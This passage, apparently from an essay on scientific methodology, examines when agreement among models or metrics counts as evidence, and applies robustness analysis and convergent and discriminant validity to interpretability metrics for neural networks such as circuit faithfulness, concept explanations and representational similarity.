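Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized Levins's strategy in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1993). They argued that if researchers know at least one of the models is true, then anything all the models imply is true. If researchers know that all the models are false, or don't know whether any is true, a shared implication may still be false. Levins intended his strategy for models with false assumptions, so on this analysis agreement among them does not show that what they imply is true. Orzack and Sober also objected that comparing models collects no data and so cannot confirm anything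 about the world.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins answered that a useful model is neither simply true nor simply false. It has a core $C$, which the modeller believes or wants to test, and a variable part $V_i$, which the modeller adds for convenience. If the core implies the result $R$ in combination with each of the variable parts, then

$$C\wedge(V_1\vee V_2\vee\dots\vee V_n)\;\Rightarrow\;R$$

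If the variable parts cover every possibility, the core alone implies the result. If they cover many possibilities but not all, researchers can be more confident that the core implies the result, but they have no proof. Observation helps researchers choose the core at the start and test its predictions later.

This is a good answer, but it makes the conclusion more modest. The models jointly support "if $C$, then $R$", and the evidence for $C$ has to come from somewhere else. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) illustrates this with predator–prey models. In the simplest one, the ratio of predators to prey averages $rb/m$, where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ is the death rate of the predators and $b$ is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that harms both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so the prey gain relative to their predators. When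 Weisberg added a limit on the prey population, and then a limit on how much a predator can eat, other features of the model changed but this effect remained. The robust theorem is that if predators and prey control each other's numbers in this way, a general pesticide will favour the prey, other things being equal. The models do not establish whether sharks and cod control each other's numbers in this way.

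Something similar holds for metrics. Suppose that the IOI circuit scores well whether researchers replace the other heads' activations with zeros, averages or values from another sentence. The agreement shows that the score does not depend on which of these replacements they use, but it does not support assumptions that all three tests share, such as that attention heads are the right units. Unlike Levins's models, each metric uses data from the actual network, so the complaint that robustness is not empirical does not apply to metrics, though the complaint about shared false assumptions still does.

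### Illusory robustness

Levins wrote about mathematical models, and Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, applied the idea to measurements, experiments, the different senses and much else. He compared a long chain of reasoning with several separate routes to the same conclusion. A derivation with 20 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of error, has a 64% chance of containing an error. But if four independent derivations each have a 20% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is only 0.16%.

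The calculation assumes independence. When that assumption is wrong, the result is what Wimsatt called illusory robustness. His main example was group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups as well as on individuals. Twelve mathematical models all allowed for it in principle, but almost all of them predicted that it would rarely matter in nature. The biologist Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overcome opposing individual selection under a wide range of conditions.

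Wade reexamined the models and found five assumptions that many of them shared. Every model included at least three, and five models included all of them. Each assumption was unrealistic and made group selection look weaker. For example, one allowed groups to differ in how long they lasted but not in how quickly they produced new groups, although differences in reproduction have far more effect on selection.

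The modellers had not set out to reach this conclusion, and some of them were sympathetic to group selection. Wimsatt attributed their agreement to a shared habit of thinking of a group as a collection of individuals, which made the same simplifications seem natural to all of them. Similarly, the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately but misunderstood the same geometry. Comparing the twelve models' predictions could not have exposed the problem, since the predictions agreed, but the beetle experiments did because their results did not depend on the modellers' assumptions.

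### When repeating a test beats varying it

On a probabilistic account, two methods are independent if their errors are conditionally independent. The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that agreement between two independent instruments supports a hypothesis more than two identical readings from one instrument. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann model instruments that may be unreliable and find that the thesis sometimes fails in their model.

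Each instrument in the model is either reliable, with probability $\rho$, or unreliable. A reliable instrument always gives the right answer. An unreliable one gives a positive report with probability $a$, whatever the truth is, and does so afresh each time. In the simplest case, where the instruments test the hypothesis directly, two positive reports have these likelihood ratios:

$$\text{one instrument, used twice:}\quad 1+\frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)a^2}$$

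$$\text{two instruments, used once each:}\quad \left(1+\frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)a}\right)^2$$

Let $a$ be 0.2. If half of the instruments are reliable, using two different ones is better than using the same one twice, with a ratio of 36 rather than 26. If only one in ten is reliable, using the same one twice is better, with a ratio of 3.8 rather than 2.4. In general, repetition is better when a single instrument of unknown reliability would detect a true hypothesis less than half of the time. An instrument that gives random reports is unlikely to give two positive ones in a row, so a second positive report is evidence that the instrument works. This can support the hypothesis more than a report from another instrument that probably doesn't work.

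Interpretability metrics seldom go wrong in this way. An unsound metric will usually give the same wrong answer when a researcher runs it again on the same network and inputs. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) changes the model so that unreliable sources have a fixed bias instead of answering at random. Repeating a test then adds no evidence. With the numbers above, the ratio for one instrument stays at 6 or 1.6 however often a researcher uses it, so two instruments are better in both cases.

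Even so, when Claveau allowed sources to be partly independent, he found cases where more independence did not mean stronger support. According to Claveau and Grenier, the thesis fails in that model only if the sources are very likely to be unreliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* presents a further model, in which reliable instruments make random errors and biased ones are not completely predictable. The thesis fails there too, but under a narrower range of conditions than in Bovens and Hartmann's model. These exceptions matter most for new, unvalidated metrics, because evidence that one of them works may be worth more than agreement with another untested metric.

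### Different assumptions

Researchers usually cannot measure how often two methods are wrong together. Listing what each method assumes is easier. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defended this approach for economics in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*. Economists often make false assumptions to keep their equations solvable, and they usually struggle to tell which of these do harm. If they can derive the same result from different false assumptions, the result does not depend on any particular one of them.

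Mechanistic Validity, a framework for evaluating claims about the insides of neural networks, similarly requires agreement between at least two methods that share no major assumptions. Two methods that estimate a component's effect from gradients do not qualify, because both assume that the network responds roughly linearly. Discovering a circuit by patching activations and then "confirming" it by patching the paths between its components does not qualify either, because the second method takes the first method's output as its input.

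However, different assumptions do not guarantee independent errors. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish ontic independence, where lines of evidence rely on different materials, assumptions or theories, from probabilistic independence. They show that ontically independent lines of evidence can support a hypothesis less together than they do individually. This happened in the artefact example, where a third passing metric lowered the odds even though the metrics could have used different formulas and theories.

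Harris argued in 2021 that the independence condition of Kuorikoski and colleagues is also implausible for the models they had in mind. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply, concedes that robust models violate the condition and that agreement among models is not enough to establish that a result is true. It defends the weaker claim that demonstrating robustness still has some value as evidence.

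### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, denies that robustness depends on independence at all. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw grains from the pollen of one plant, *Clarkia pulchella*, jittering in water. He thought their unusual shape might explain the motion, but pollen from other plants jittered too. A vital force in living matter might also have explained it, but he saw the same motion in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the grains kept moving. Perrin concluded that the cause must be movement within the liquid.

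These experiments were not independent in any of the usual senses. They shared most of their equipment and procedures, so a scientist who learned that one of them was misleading would have had good reason to doubt the others. They were convincing together because each one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. This is Schupbach's general account of what makes methods diverse. A new method adds something if we would expect the same result from it under the hypothesis but a different one under some surviving rival.

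The gain depends on how plausible the rival was. Let $H$ be the hypothesis, $H'$ an incompatible rival and $E$ the results so far. Suppose that the new method is almost certain to give the result if $H$ is true and almost certain not to if $H'$ is true. If it does give the result, then it follows from Schupbach's derivation that the new probability of $H$ is approximately

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{1-P(H'\mid E)}$$

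or higher, since the new result may count against other rivals as well. If the hypothesis has a probability of 50% and the rival 30%, eliminating the rival raises the hypothesis to at least 71%. Eliminating a rival that had a probability of 1% barely helps.

The artefact example illustrates how this differs from independence. There, 320 true claims and 76.5 false ones passed the first two metrics, and a third metric that was open to the same artefact lowered the odds from 4.2 to 3.4. Consider two alternatives:

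- A metric whose errors are independent of the first two, and which passes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, would raise the odds to about 17 to 1.
- A metric that fails every claim with the artefact but passes everything else would raise them to about 218 to 1, because only 1.5 false claims would remain.

The second metric passes 85% of false claims, so it would be useless on its own. But as a follow-up to the other two, it is far better than the generally accurate metric.

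A drawback of the account is that researchers have to know what the rival explanations are. Schupbach's derivation includes a catch-all for every explanation that nobody has considered, and a method chosen to eliminate a known rival may do nothing to rule out the catch-all. Harris (2025) also argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that the account is of limited use when models, rather than experiments, agree.

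### The three accounts applied to a pair of metrics

Suppose the IOI circuit preserves 87% of the logit difference under mean ablation and a similar share under resampling ablation. How much evidence does the second score add to the first?

On the probabilistic account, agreement between the two metrics probably adds little support for a claim. Both use the same network, sentences, circuit and score, so a claim that wrongly passes one is likely to pass the other.

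On the account based on assumptions, the second score adds evidence because the two metrics make different assumptions about what counts as a neutral replacement. Their agreement shows that the result does not depend on that choice, the only assumption on which they differ. By the standard of Mechanistic Validity, however, they would not count as two methods, because both rely on intervening in the network.

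On the explanatory account, whether the second metric adds support depends on what else could explain the first score. The network may never produce the average activations on any real sentence, so a sceptic might suspect that the circuit scored well only because the averages put the rest of the network into an unnatural state. Resampling uses activations from a real sentence, so if the sceptic were right, the score should change. If it does not, the second metric provides evidence against the sceptic's explanation, even though it is almost the same as the first. But if the sceptic suspects that the circuit only works on the 15 templates behind Wang and colleagues' sentences, the second metric adds nothing.

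The accounts can also disagree in the other direction. Mechanistic Validity gives a hypothetical example in which a method that only inspects the network's weights, without running it, picks out 24 heads, and 20 of them are among the 26 in the IOI circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share only about four heads. The two methods share almost no assumptions, so their agreement is strong evidence on the account based on assumptions. It is also strong evidence on the explanatory account if the rival explanation is that the ablations distorted the network, since inspecting weights distorts nothing. But the agreement is no evidence against the rival explanation that the computation takes place in units other than whole heads, because both methods could only return a list of heads.

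The explanatory account is the most useful one for choosing which metric to run next. We still need the probabilistic account to judge how much evidence the result provides, because a metric meant to rule out a rival explanation may do so only some of the time.

### Climate models with shared ancestors

Climate scientists have worked on this problem longer than interpretability researchers have. They use many global models and often treat agreement between them as a reason for confidence. Schupbach cites a survey by Pirtle and colleagues that found 118 articles doing this in six leading climate journals. He also cites the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, whose argument that greenhouse gases cause global warming rests partly on the fact that 14 different models all include them as a key cause.

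But the models are related, because research centres borrow code from one another and build new models out of old ones. Masson and Knutti, in *Climate Model Genealogy* (2011), grouped models by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were. Models from the same institution resembled each other closely, and so did models from different institutions that used versions of the same atmosphere code.

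In *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011), Pennell and Reichler compared how well 24 models reproduced the climate of the twentieth century. They estimated that the models were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent ones, depending on the method. Models from the same centre accounted for only part of the overlap. By the formula for the effective number, an average error correlation of only 0.07 to 0.10 would produce a reduction of this size.

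Agreement among the 24 models doesn't always count as agreement among eight independent ones, because a single effective number doesn't show which assumptions the models share. If two models share their ocean code but represent clouds differently, their agreement can help to show that a result does not come from the way either of them treats clouds. Agreement between two models that have no code in common but simplify clouds in the same way can't show this.

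Climate models also have good support for their common core. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, without using a climate model. This supplies the separate evidence for $C$ that Levins's argument needs. Interpretability has less evidence of this kind. It is still an open question whether attention heads are the right units for describing a language model.

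### Discordant evidence and the problem of counting methods

The philosopher Stegenga points out that different methods often give conflicting evidence. The no-coincidence argument applies only when they agree. The IOI circuit, for example, did well on some tests and badly on others. Someone who reported only the logit difference and the removal of random heads would have had a robust finding.

Defenders of robustness analysis can reply that disagreement is part of the method, since the last step of Wimsatt's procedure is to explain why a result doesn't hold in some cases. For example, early electron microscope images of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure, named the mesosome, that appeared only with some ways of preparing the samples. Biologists eventually decided that the preparation was creating it. On this reading, the disagreement was more informative than further agreement would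 have been. The reply works when researchers can find out why the methods disagree. Otherwise, they still have to decide how much weight to give each method, and robustness analysis provides no way to do that.

Robert Hudson reads the same history differently. In *Seeing Things* (2014), he argues that scientists rarely rely on robustness and are right not to. Several preparation methods produced mesosomes, so counting agreements could easily have supported a false claim. In his view, biologists rejected mesosomes because they learned which methods were reliable. Similarly, he argues that Perrin trusted one set of measurements, of how grains spread out at different heights in a liquid, and used it to calibrate the others.

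Hudson is right that one well-validated method can be better than several doubtful ones, and Bovens and Hartmann's model gives a reason why. His argument is less convincing as a general case against robustness. If Perrin had found that twelve methods disagreed with his preferred one, he would have had reason to doubt its result, so their agreement must have been some evidence for it. Hudson's advice is also harder to follow in interpretability, where researchers have no trusted metric for large language models. They can calibrate metrics on small networks with known programs, but must then assume that the metrics work equally well on large ones.

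Stegenga also points out that it is hard to decide whether two methods are different. Are KL divergence and logit difference two methods if researchers compute both from the same ablated runs? Is CKA a different method when they apply it to another layer? The no-coincidence argument depends on the answer, since each additional method strengthens it. On Schupbach's account, researchers don't need a general rule, because two methods are different if one can rule out a rival explanation that the other cannot. But this only helps with rival explanations someone has thought of.

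Psychologists have long taken a more empirical approach, measuring several traits with several methods and checking whether the scores depend more on the trait or on the method. Wimsatt borrowed from this work when he described the shared assumptions of the group-selection models as a kind of method bias.

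## Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they have long defended new tests by showing that they correlate with older tests of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called this convergent validity and argued that researchers also need discriminant validity, which means that measures of different properties agree less than measures of the same property. A correlation of 0.6 between a new anxiety test and an established one is much weaker evidence that the new test measures anxiety if the new test also correlates at 0.6 with a vocabulary test.

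### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Researchers check both kinds of validity by measuring at least two properties, each with at least two methods, and correlating every score with every other. The table of correlations is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix (psychologists call a property a "trait").

Suppose researchers have 200 written explanations of what parts of a network do. Human raters score each one for faithfulness and for readability (how easily a person can understand it). A language model then scores the explanations for the same two properties.

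| | Humans: faithfulness | Humans: readability | Model: faithfulness | Model: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: faithfulness | (0.85) | | | |
| Humans: readability | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Model: faithfulness | 0.55 | 0.40 | (0.85) | |
| Model: readability | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | (0.85) |

The matrix has four kinds of entry:

- The values in brackets are reliabilities. They give the correlation between two rounds of the same measurement.
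- The 0.55s compare the same property across different methods. Campbell and Fiske called these entries the validity diagonal.
- The 0.70s compare different properties within one method.
- The 0.40s compare different properties across different methods.

The human raters' faithfulness scores correlate more strongly with their own readability scores (0.70) than with the language model's faithfulness scores (0.55). Perhaps the raters formed one general impression of each explanation and reported it twice. If fluent writing raises both the humans' and the model's scores, their faithfulness scores could correlate at 0.55, which looks like fairly good agreement, even if neither set of scores measures faithfulness.

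Campbell and Fiske proposed four criteria:

1. Correlations between different measures of the same property should be clearly above zero and large enough to take seriously. The 0.55s pass.
2. Each of them should be higher than the correlations in its row and column that differ in both property and method. This holds too, since 0.55 is more than 0.40.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different properties measured by the same method. Here the example fails, because 0.55 is less than 0.70.
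4. The properties should be related in the same pattern whichever methods the researchers use. If human raters' faithfulness scores are closer to their completeness scores than to their readability scores, the same should be true of the model's. This takes at least three properties, so it does not apply to the example.

A study that reports only how well several metrics agree about one property can check the first criterion and none of the others.

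Scores that fail the third criterion are not necessarily worthless. Faithful explanations might tend to be more readable, in which case even perfect methods would produce correlated scores. To find out whether this explains the correlation, researchers have to estimate how much of each score comes from the property being measured and how much from the method.

### Method variance and factor models

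Method variance is variation in scores that comes from how the property is measured rather than from the property itself. In the example, it would include the raters' liking for fluent prose. For a circuit metric, it might include a tendency to favour larger circuits. Unlike random error, method variance recurs when researchers repeat the measurement, so high reliability does not rule it out.

Factor models try to separate the two. In a simple version, the score that method $a$ gives an explanation for property $i$ is

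$$x_{ia}=\sqrt{t}\,T_i+\sqrt{m}\,M_a+e_{ia}$$

Here $T_i$ is how much of the property the explanation really has, $M_a$ is how much it appeals to the method for other reasons, and $e_{ia}$ is random error. All the scores have a variance of 1, of which $t$ comes from the property and $m$ from the method. Let $\phi$ be the correlation between the two properties and $\psi$ the correlation between the two methods' biases. If the properties are unrelated to the biases, the three correlations in the matrix give three equations:

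$$t+m\psi=0.55,\qquad t\phi+m=0.70,\qquad t\phi+m\psi=0.40$$

There are four unknowns, so the equations have many solutions. Two of them are:

| | If the methods' biases are unrelated | If the properties are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the property | 55% | 15% |
| Variance from the method | 30% | 70% |
| Random error | 15% | 15% |
| Correlation between the properties | 0.73 | 0 |
| Correlation between the methods' biases | 0 | 0.57 |

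Both solutions reproduce the matrix perfectly. In the first, the whole correlation of 0.55 comes from the property. In the second, 0.15 comes from the property and the other 0.40 from biases shared by the humans and the model.

A larger matrix does not always solve this problem. If each score can depend on its property and its method to a different degree, two properties and two methods give six correlations and ten unknowns, while three of each give 36 correlations and 24 unknowns. But if all the scores depend on their properties and methods to about the same degree, and the properties are about equally correlated with one another, as are the biases, the problem again reduces to three equations with four unknowns, however large the matrix is. In practice, the estimation often fails to reach a solution or produces impossible results such as negative variances, and psychologists disagree about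 which version of the model to use.

A popular simplification leaves out the method factors and allows errors to correlate only within the same method. It is easier to estimate because it assumes that different methods have no biases in common. In the example, this assumption selects the solution in which the property explains 55% of the variance. Researchers worried about false convergence can't assume this, because shared bias is what they want to test for.

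### Whether the property causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden made a more basic objection in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argued that a test measures a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations cannot establish this. For example, people's height and weight are correlated, but scales do not measure height, even when two sets of scales agree.

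The scales example could easily have a counterpart in interpretability. Larger circuits usually reproduce more of a network's behaviour, so the number of heads in a circuit would tend to correlate with its faithfulness. The number of connections would too, and the two counts would agree closely with each other. But neither measures faithfulness, because a researcher could raise both by adding heads that do nothing.

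The measured property must also exist. If GPT-2 small has no single set of heads that performs the IOI task, two methods that return the same list of heads cannot be measuring membership in that set.

The matrix is still useful for exposing bad sets of metrics, because comparing a correlation of 0.70 with one of 0.55 requires no causal theory. But a set that meets all four criteria could be measuring something that only correlates with the intended property. Interpretability researchers are better placed than psychologists to investigate this, because they can build small networks that differ in a known way and check whether the score changes with that difference.

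### A matrix for concept-based explanations

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, applied Campbell and Fiske's method to language models. A concept-based explanation is a claim that a pattern in a layer's activations stands for something people would recognise, such as the points of the compass. In the simplest case, the concept is a direction $v$ in activation space, and is active to the extent that the activations $h$ point that way.

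The faithfulness metrics change the activations and measure how much the output changes. One kind of change removes the concept with the smallest possible edit:

$$h'=h-\frac{v^\top h}{v^\top v}\,v$$

One of the two methods adds a tiny amount of the concept. Li and colleagues scored the effect by the change in prediction error, the KL divergence, the logit of the predicted token and the logit of the correct token. Pairing the two methods with these four scores gives eight combinations, but one was too slow to compute, so seven remained.

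The readability metrics measure how similar the words that activate a concept most are to each other (the input side), or how similar the tokens that the concept makes more likely are (the output side). Some formulas count how often the words occur together in text, and others compare their embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent them. Li and colleagues also tested an existing method in which GPT-4 describes a concept from a few examples and uses that description to predict where the concept will be active.

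They ran all of these on 200 concepts from Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Half the concepts were single neurons, and the rest came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few directions at a time.

Before comparing metrics, they checked reliability by repeating each measurement and by comparing ten batches of text. They dropped four metrics that fell below 0.9 on one of these checks, including the GPT-4 method. Noisy metrics correlate weakly with everything, so keeping them would make discriminant validity look better than it is.

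Among the remaining metrics, faithfulness scores had Kendall correlations of about 0.5 with each other on average, and of 0 to 0.3 with readability scores. Kendall correlation compares how two metrics rank each pair of concepts. The results were similar in other layers and in GPT-2 small.

This is much better than the invented matrix, but it leaves out the comparison that caused the problem there. All the faithfulness metrics work by changing activations, and all the readability metrics work by comparing words. No method measures both properties, so Campbell and Fiske's third criterion cannot be applied to this pair. The low correlations between faithfulness and readability might therefore reflect a difference between the properties, or only a difference between the methods.

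The faithfulness metrics also show signs of method variance. Metrics that used the same kind of change to the activations, or the same way of scoring the output, agreed more than the others. The two logit metrics agreed especially well, since the predicted token is often the correct one. The average of 0.5 therefore includes some pairs that are nearly the same metric.

Pooling sparse-autoencoder concepts with neurons may also have raised the correlations. The sparse-autoencoder concepts scored higher than the neurons on every metric that Li and colleagues compared. Pooling two such groups can make metrics correlate even if they rank the concepts within each group completely differently.

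The evidence for the readability metrics is stronger. Three people rated the readability of each concept's input and output words. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations between their ratings and the best automatic metric, which compares the directions of the words' embeddings.

| | Human ratings: input side | Human ratings: output side |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic metric: input side | 0.70 | 0.24 |
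| Automatic metric: output side | 0.23 | 0.80 |

The human ratings and the formula's scores agree about each side, but there is little agreement across sides. The automatic scores for the two sides also had a Kendall correlation of less than 0.15, even though they come from the same formula. The automatic input score had a Kendall correlation of 0.56 with the human ratings of the input words. It therefore agreed much more with a very different method measuring the same property than with the same formula measuring another property, as the third criterion requires.

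### When a metric correlates with nothing

A low correlation between two metrics can mean that one of them measures nothing, even though it may reassure someone worried about shared error. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. It studies attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output. The inputs were documents such as forms and receipts, and the parts were words, their positions on the page and patches of the image.

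Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on eight datasets and four networks, using 17 evaluation metrics. Most of the faithfulness metrics remove parts of the document and check whether the output changes as the attribution scores imply. For example, one removes the supposedly most important parts first and measures how quickly the network loses confidence in its answer. The researchers then correlated the metrics' rankings of the attribution methods:

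- Five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with each other.
- Another, Sensitivity-N, correlated with the rest at around 0.5 to 0.65.
- Monotonicity Correlation had only a weak correlation, with one of the five.
- Monotonicity and Infidelity did not correlate with any other faithfulness metric.

Saifullah and colleagues found that the last two metrics, Monotonicity and Infidelity, could not distinguish between the attribution methods, and judged both unsuitable for this setting. Correlation alone would have made them look like ideal additions. Monotonicity is 1 if the network's output changes steadily in one direction as parts of the input are removed, and 0 otherwise. A little noise is enough to break the pattern, so nearly every score was 0. Infidelity adds noise to the input, whereas most of the other metrics replace parts of it, but it gave almost the same score to every method except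 the two that rely on attention.

A metric can have errors unrelated to those of other metrics and still add no evidence. Suppose a claim has passed one good metric, and the odds that it is true are now 4 to 1. The researcher then tosses a coin and counts heads as a second pass. The coin's errors are unrelated to the metric's, so the formula for the effective number of metrics gives 2. But true and false claims are equally likely to get heads, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

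Noise can also hide a shared flaw. Random error lowers the correlation between two metrics according to

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the two reliabilities and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation without random error. Two metrics with reliabilities of 0.2 will correlate at only 0.2 even if they are identical apart from the noise. If a researcher reduces the noise by using more inputs, the correlation will rise, and any bias they share will remain.

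An uncorrelated metric is worth keeping if it is reliable and distinguishes between cases. Monotonicity Correlation may be an example. It correlated with almost none of the other metrics but gave two of the attribution methods clearly better scores than the rest, so it may measure a different aspect of faithfulness, or it may consistently measure something irrelevant. Its correlations with the other faithfulness metrics can't show which.

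The strong agreement among the other five metrics needs the same scrutiny. Occlusion, which Saifullah and colleagues rated best overall, replaces a small window of the input with neutral values and records the effect on the output. The metrics that ranked it highly also replace parts of the input, and they used the same neutral values and the same division into parts as the attribution methods. The testing method therefore gave occlusion an advantage. This can't be the whole explanation, because raw attention scores also ranked near the top for faithfulness and do not depend on replacing anything.

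### What a disagreement can mean

Researchers also have to interpret conflicting results from metrics that are supposed to measure the same thing. One example comes from Mechanistic Validity, a website that sorts existing interpretability methods into a scheme for judging claims about circuits. Its standard for independent methods came up in the discussion of robustness. The pages that set out its criteria name no author or organisation. One of them gives 16 May 2026 as its last update, and the project still lists some of its main experiments as planned.

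The example concerns subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "the keys". One method picked out components by analysing the network's weights. The other, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate what would happen if a researcher patched each connection. The project compared the two lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

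$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* reports a result close to zero. Two random lists of 12 heads from the network's 144 would share one head on average and have an index of about 0.04. So for lists this short, a result near zero is roughly what one would expect from unrelated methods.

The project's account of the IOI circuit is inconsistent. Mechanistic Validity's *F — How to Run a Convergence Check* calls both the subject–verb and the IOI circuits "Underdetermined" because of the near-zero overlap. But Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* gives the IOI circuit an overlap of about 0.67 between patching and weight analysis, labels this a "project estimate", and calls it strong convergence. The project's hypothetical example, in which lists of 24 and 26 heads share 20, gives the same figure, so the estimate may not come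 from an experiment. The subject–verb result is therefore the better one to discuss, though the project does not publish the lists behind it.

The project gives three possible readings of the disagreement.

One of the methods may be flawed. Weight analysis might have picked heads that look capable of the task but stay inactive on real sentences, or edge attribution patching might have missed important components because their gradients were small.

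Both methods may be accurate but measure different properties. The weights show what a component could do, whereas attribution estimates how much it affects the output on particular inputs. A list of people who can drive and a list of people who drove to work today could both be accurate yet have few names in common.

The third possibility is that the construct is vague. "The subject–verb agreement circuit" might mean only the components that choose the verb, or also those that find the subject and detect whether it is plural. A similar ambiguity explains how the IOI circuit can be said to have either three heads or 26. Even an exact definition may not single out one circuit. In experiments on small networks, researchers have found several circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms that match the same network.

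Mechanistic Validity's *G — How to Handle Instrument Disagreement* proposes experiments to decide between some of these readings. Researchers would run a version of interchange interventions on both sets of components, in which they train a direction in activation space to carry the relevant information and then swap activations along that direction only. If the weight-analysis components did no better than random directions while the attribution components did much better, the researchers would conclude that weight analysis was wrong. If patching the weight-analysis components had a large effect on the output, they would conclude that attribution was wrong. If the weight-analysis components did well on interchange interventions but had little effect when patched, and the attribution components showed the opposite pattern, both methods would be right about different things.

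The plan has two weaknesses. First, none of its outcomes would indicate that the construct is vague. To investigate that, a researcher would have to state several definitions of the circuit and test each one. Second, the tests resemble one side's methods more than the other's, because attribution, patching and interchange interventions all estimate or measure the effect of changing activations. If subject–verb agreement has backup heads like those in the IOI circuit, weight analysis could correctly identify a head that all the other tests miss, and researchers would wrongly conclude that weight analysis had failed.

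### Whether agreeing methods must come from different families

Mechanistic Validity counts agreement as convergence only if the methods come from different "evidence families". Its *Evidence Families* lists six, including causal evidence from interventions, structural evidence from weights, and behavioural evidence from outputs. Its reasoning is that families fail in different ways. A backup head can make the results of an ablation misleading, but not those of a weight analysis, and an ablation can reveal that a structure in the weights is unused. In terms of the Eckhardt–Lee model, different false claims should be difficult for different families.

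This argument is good for weights and interventions, but the family labels do not always match it. The scheme lists ablation as causal and faithfulness scores, such as logit difference recovered, as behavioural, yet a circuit's faithfulness score usually comes from an ablation too. A researcher could find a circuit by ablation, score it by ablation and report agreement between two families, even though the same artefact could affect both results.

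Some methods are also hard to classify. The project accepts that interchange interventions along a trained direction provide both causal and representational evidence. It also states its rule for convergence in two incompatible ways. Under the first, two causal methods never count as convergent. The second counts any two methods from different rows of a table, which allows activation patching and edge attribution patching to converge even though both are causal. The table also includes bootstrap stability, which recomputes a score on resampled inputs, so under the second version a metric could converge with a check on its own stability.

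The threshold for agreement is another problem. The project uses a Jaccard index of at least 0.5, which it describes as reasonable for circuits of up to 20 components, but this is far too easy to reach with long lists. Two random lists that each contain two-thirds of a network's heads would have an index of about 0.5. Mechanistic Validity's *F03 — Convergent Validity* also recommends Cohen's kappa, which avoids this problem by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

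Researchers could measure how much two methods have in common by running both on several tasks, rather than trusting family labels. Mechanistic Validity's *measurement theory* page suggests a multitrait-multimethod matrix in which the traits are circuits for different tasks. If edge attribution patching and weight analysis agree about the IOI circuit, the circuits they find should resemble each other more than attribution's IOI circuit resembles the one it finds for another task. Otherwise, attribution may be picking out the same influential heads whatever the task.

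The project's construct validity page describes Campbell and Fiske's third criterion but gives the formula for their second. The invented matrix would satisfy the formula, since 0.55 is more than 0.40, but fail the criterion described in the text. The measurement theory page has the right comparison but adds that scores from the same method must correlate more across circuits than scores from different methods do. Two methods without any method variance would fail this requirement, because those correlations would be equal.

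A simpler test of discriminant validity needs only one circuit and two tasks. If $F_1$ is the circuit's faithfulness on the task it is meant to explain and $F_2$ is its faithfulness on a related task, the selectivity ratio is

$$S=\frac{F_1-F_2}{F_1}$$

A circuit that scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.80 on subject–verb agreement would have a selectivity of 0.08, so most of its score would not be specific to IOI. The choice of comparison task matters because almost any circuit for names would do badly on modular arithmetic. According to Mechanistic Validity, no known published circuit paper reports this selectivity ratio.

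The family rule is easier to apply to geometric metrics. It puts RSA and CKA, whose formulas have much in common, in the same family, so agreement between them would not count as convergence.

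## Geometric metrics that share a formula or a baseline

A researcher can compute RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance from one table of inner products for each network, without going back to the activations. Agreement among the three is therefore doubtful evidence that two networks are similar. A high similarity score on one metric may guarantee a high score on another, in which case the second adds no evidence. Unrelated networks may also score high on all three.

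### One table behind several metrics

Let $K_X=XX^\top$ for centred activations $X$. The entry for inputs $i$ and $j$ is the inner product of their activations. The squared distance between the two inputs is

$$\|x_i-x_j\|^2=(K_X)_{ii}+(K_X)_{jj}-2(K_X)_{ij}$$

so the table fixes every distance that RSA (with ordinary Euclidean distance) and neighbour overlap use. CKA compares $K_X$ with $K_Y$ entry by entry. Procrustes distance needs the overall size of each cloud of points, which is the sum of the table's diagonal, and the singular values of $X^\top Y$, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $K_XK_Y$.

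*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks geometric comparisons by how much of this table they preserve. If CKA is exactly 1, the distances in one space are all the same multiple of the distances in the other. The distances then have the same rank order, so RSA is 1, and every input has the same neighbours, so neighbour overlap is 1. The reverse does not hold, because replacing every distance in one space with its square root generally lowers CKA but keeps the rank order, so RSA and neighbour overlap stay at 1.

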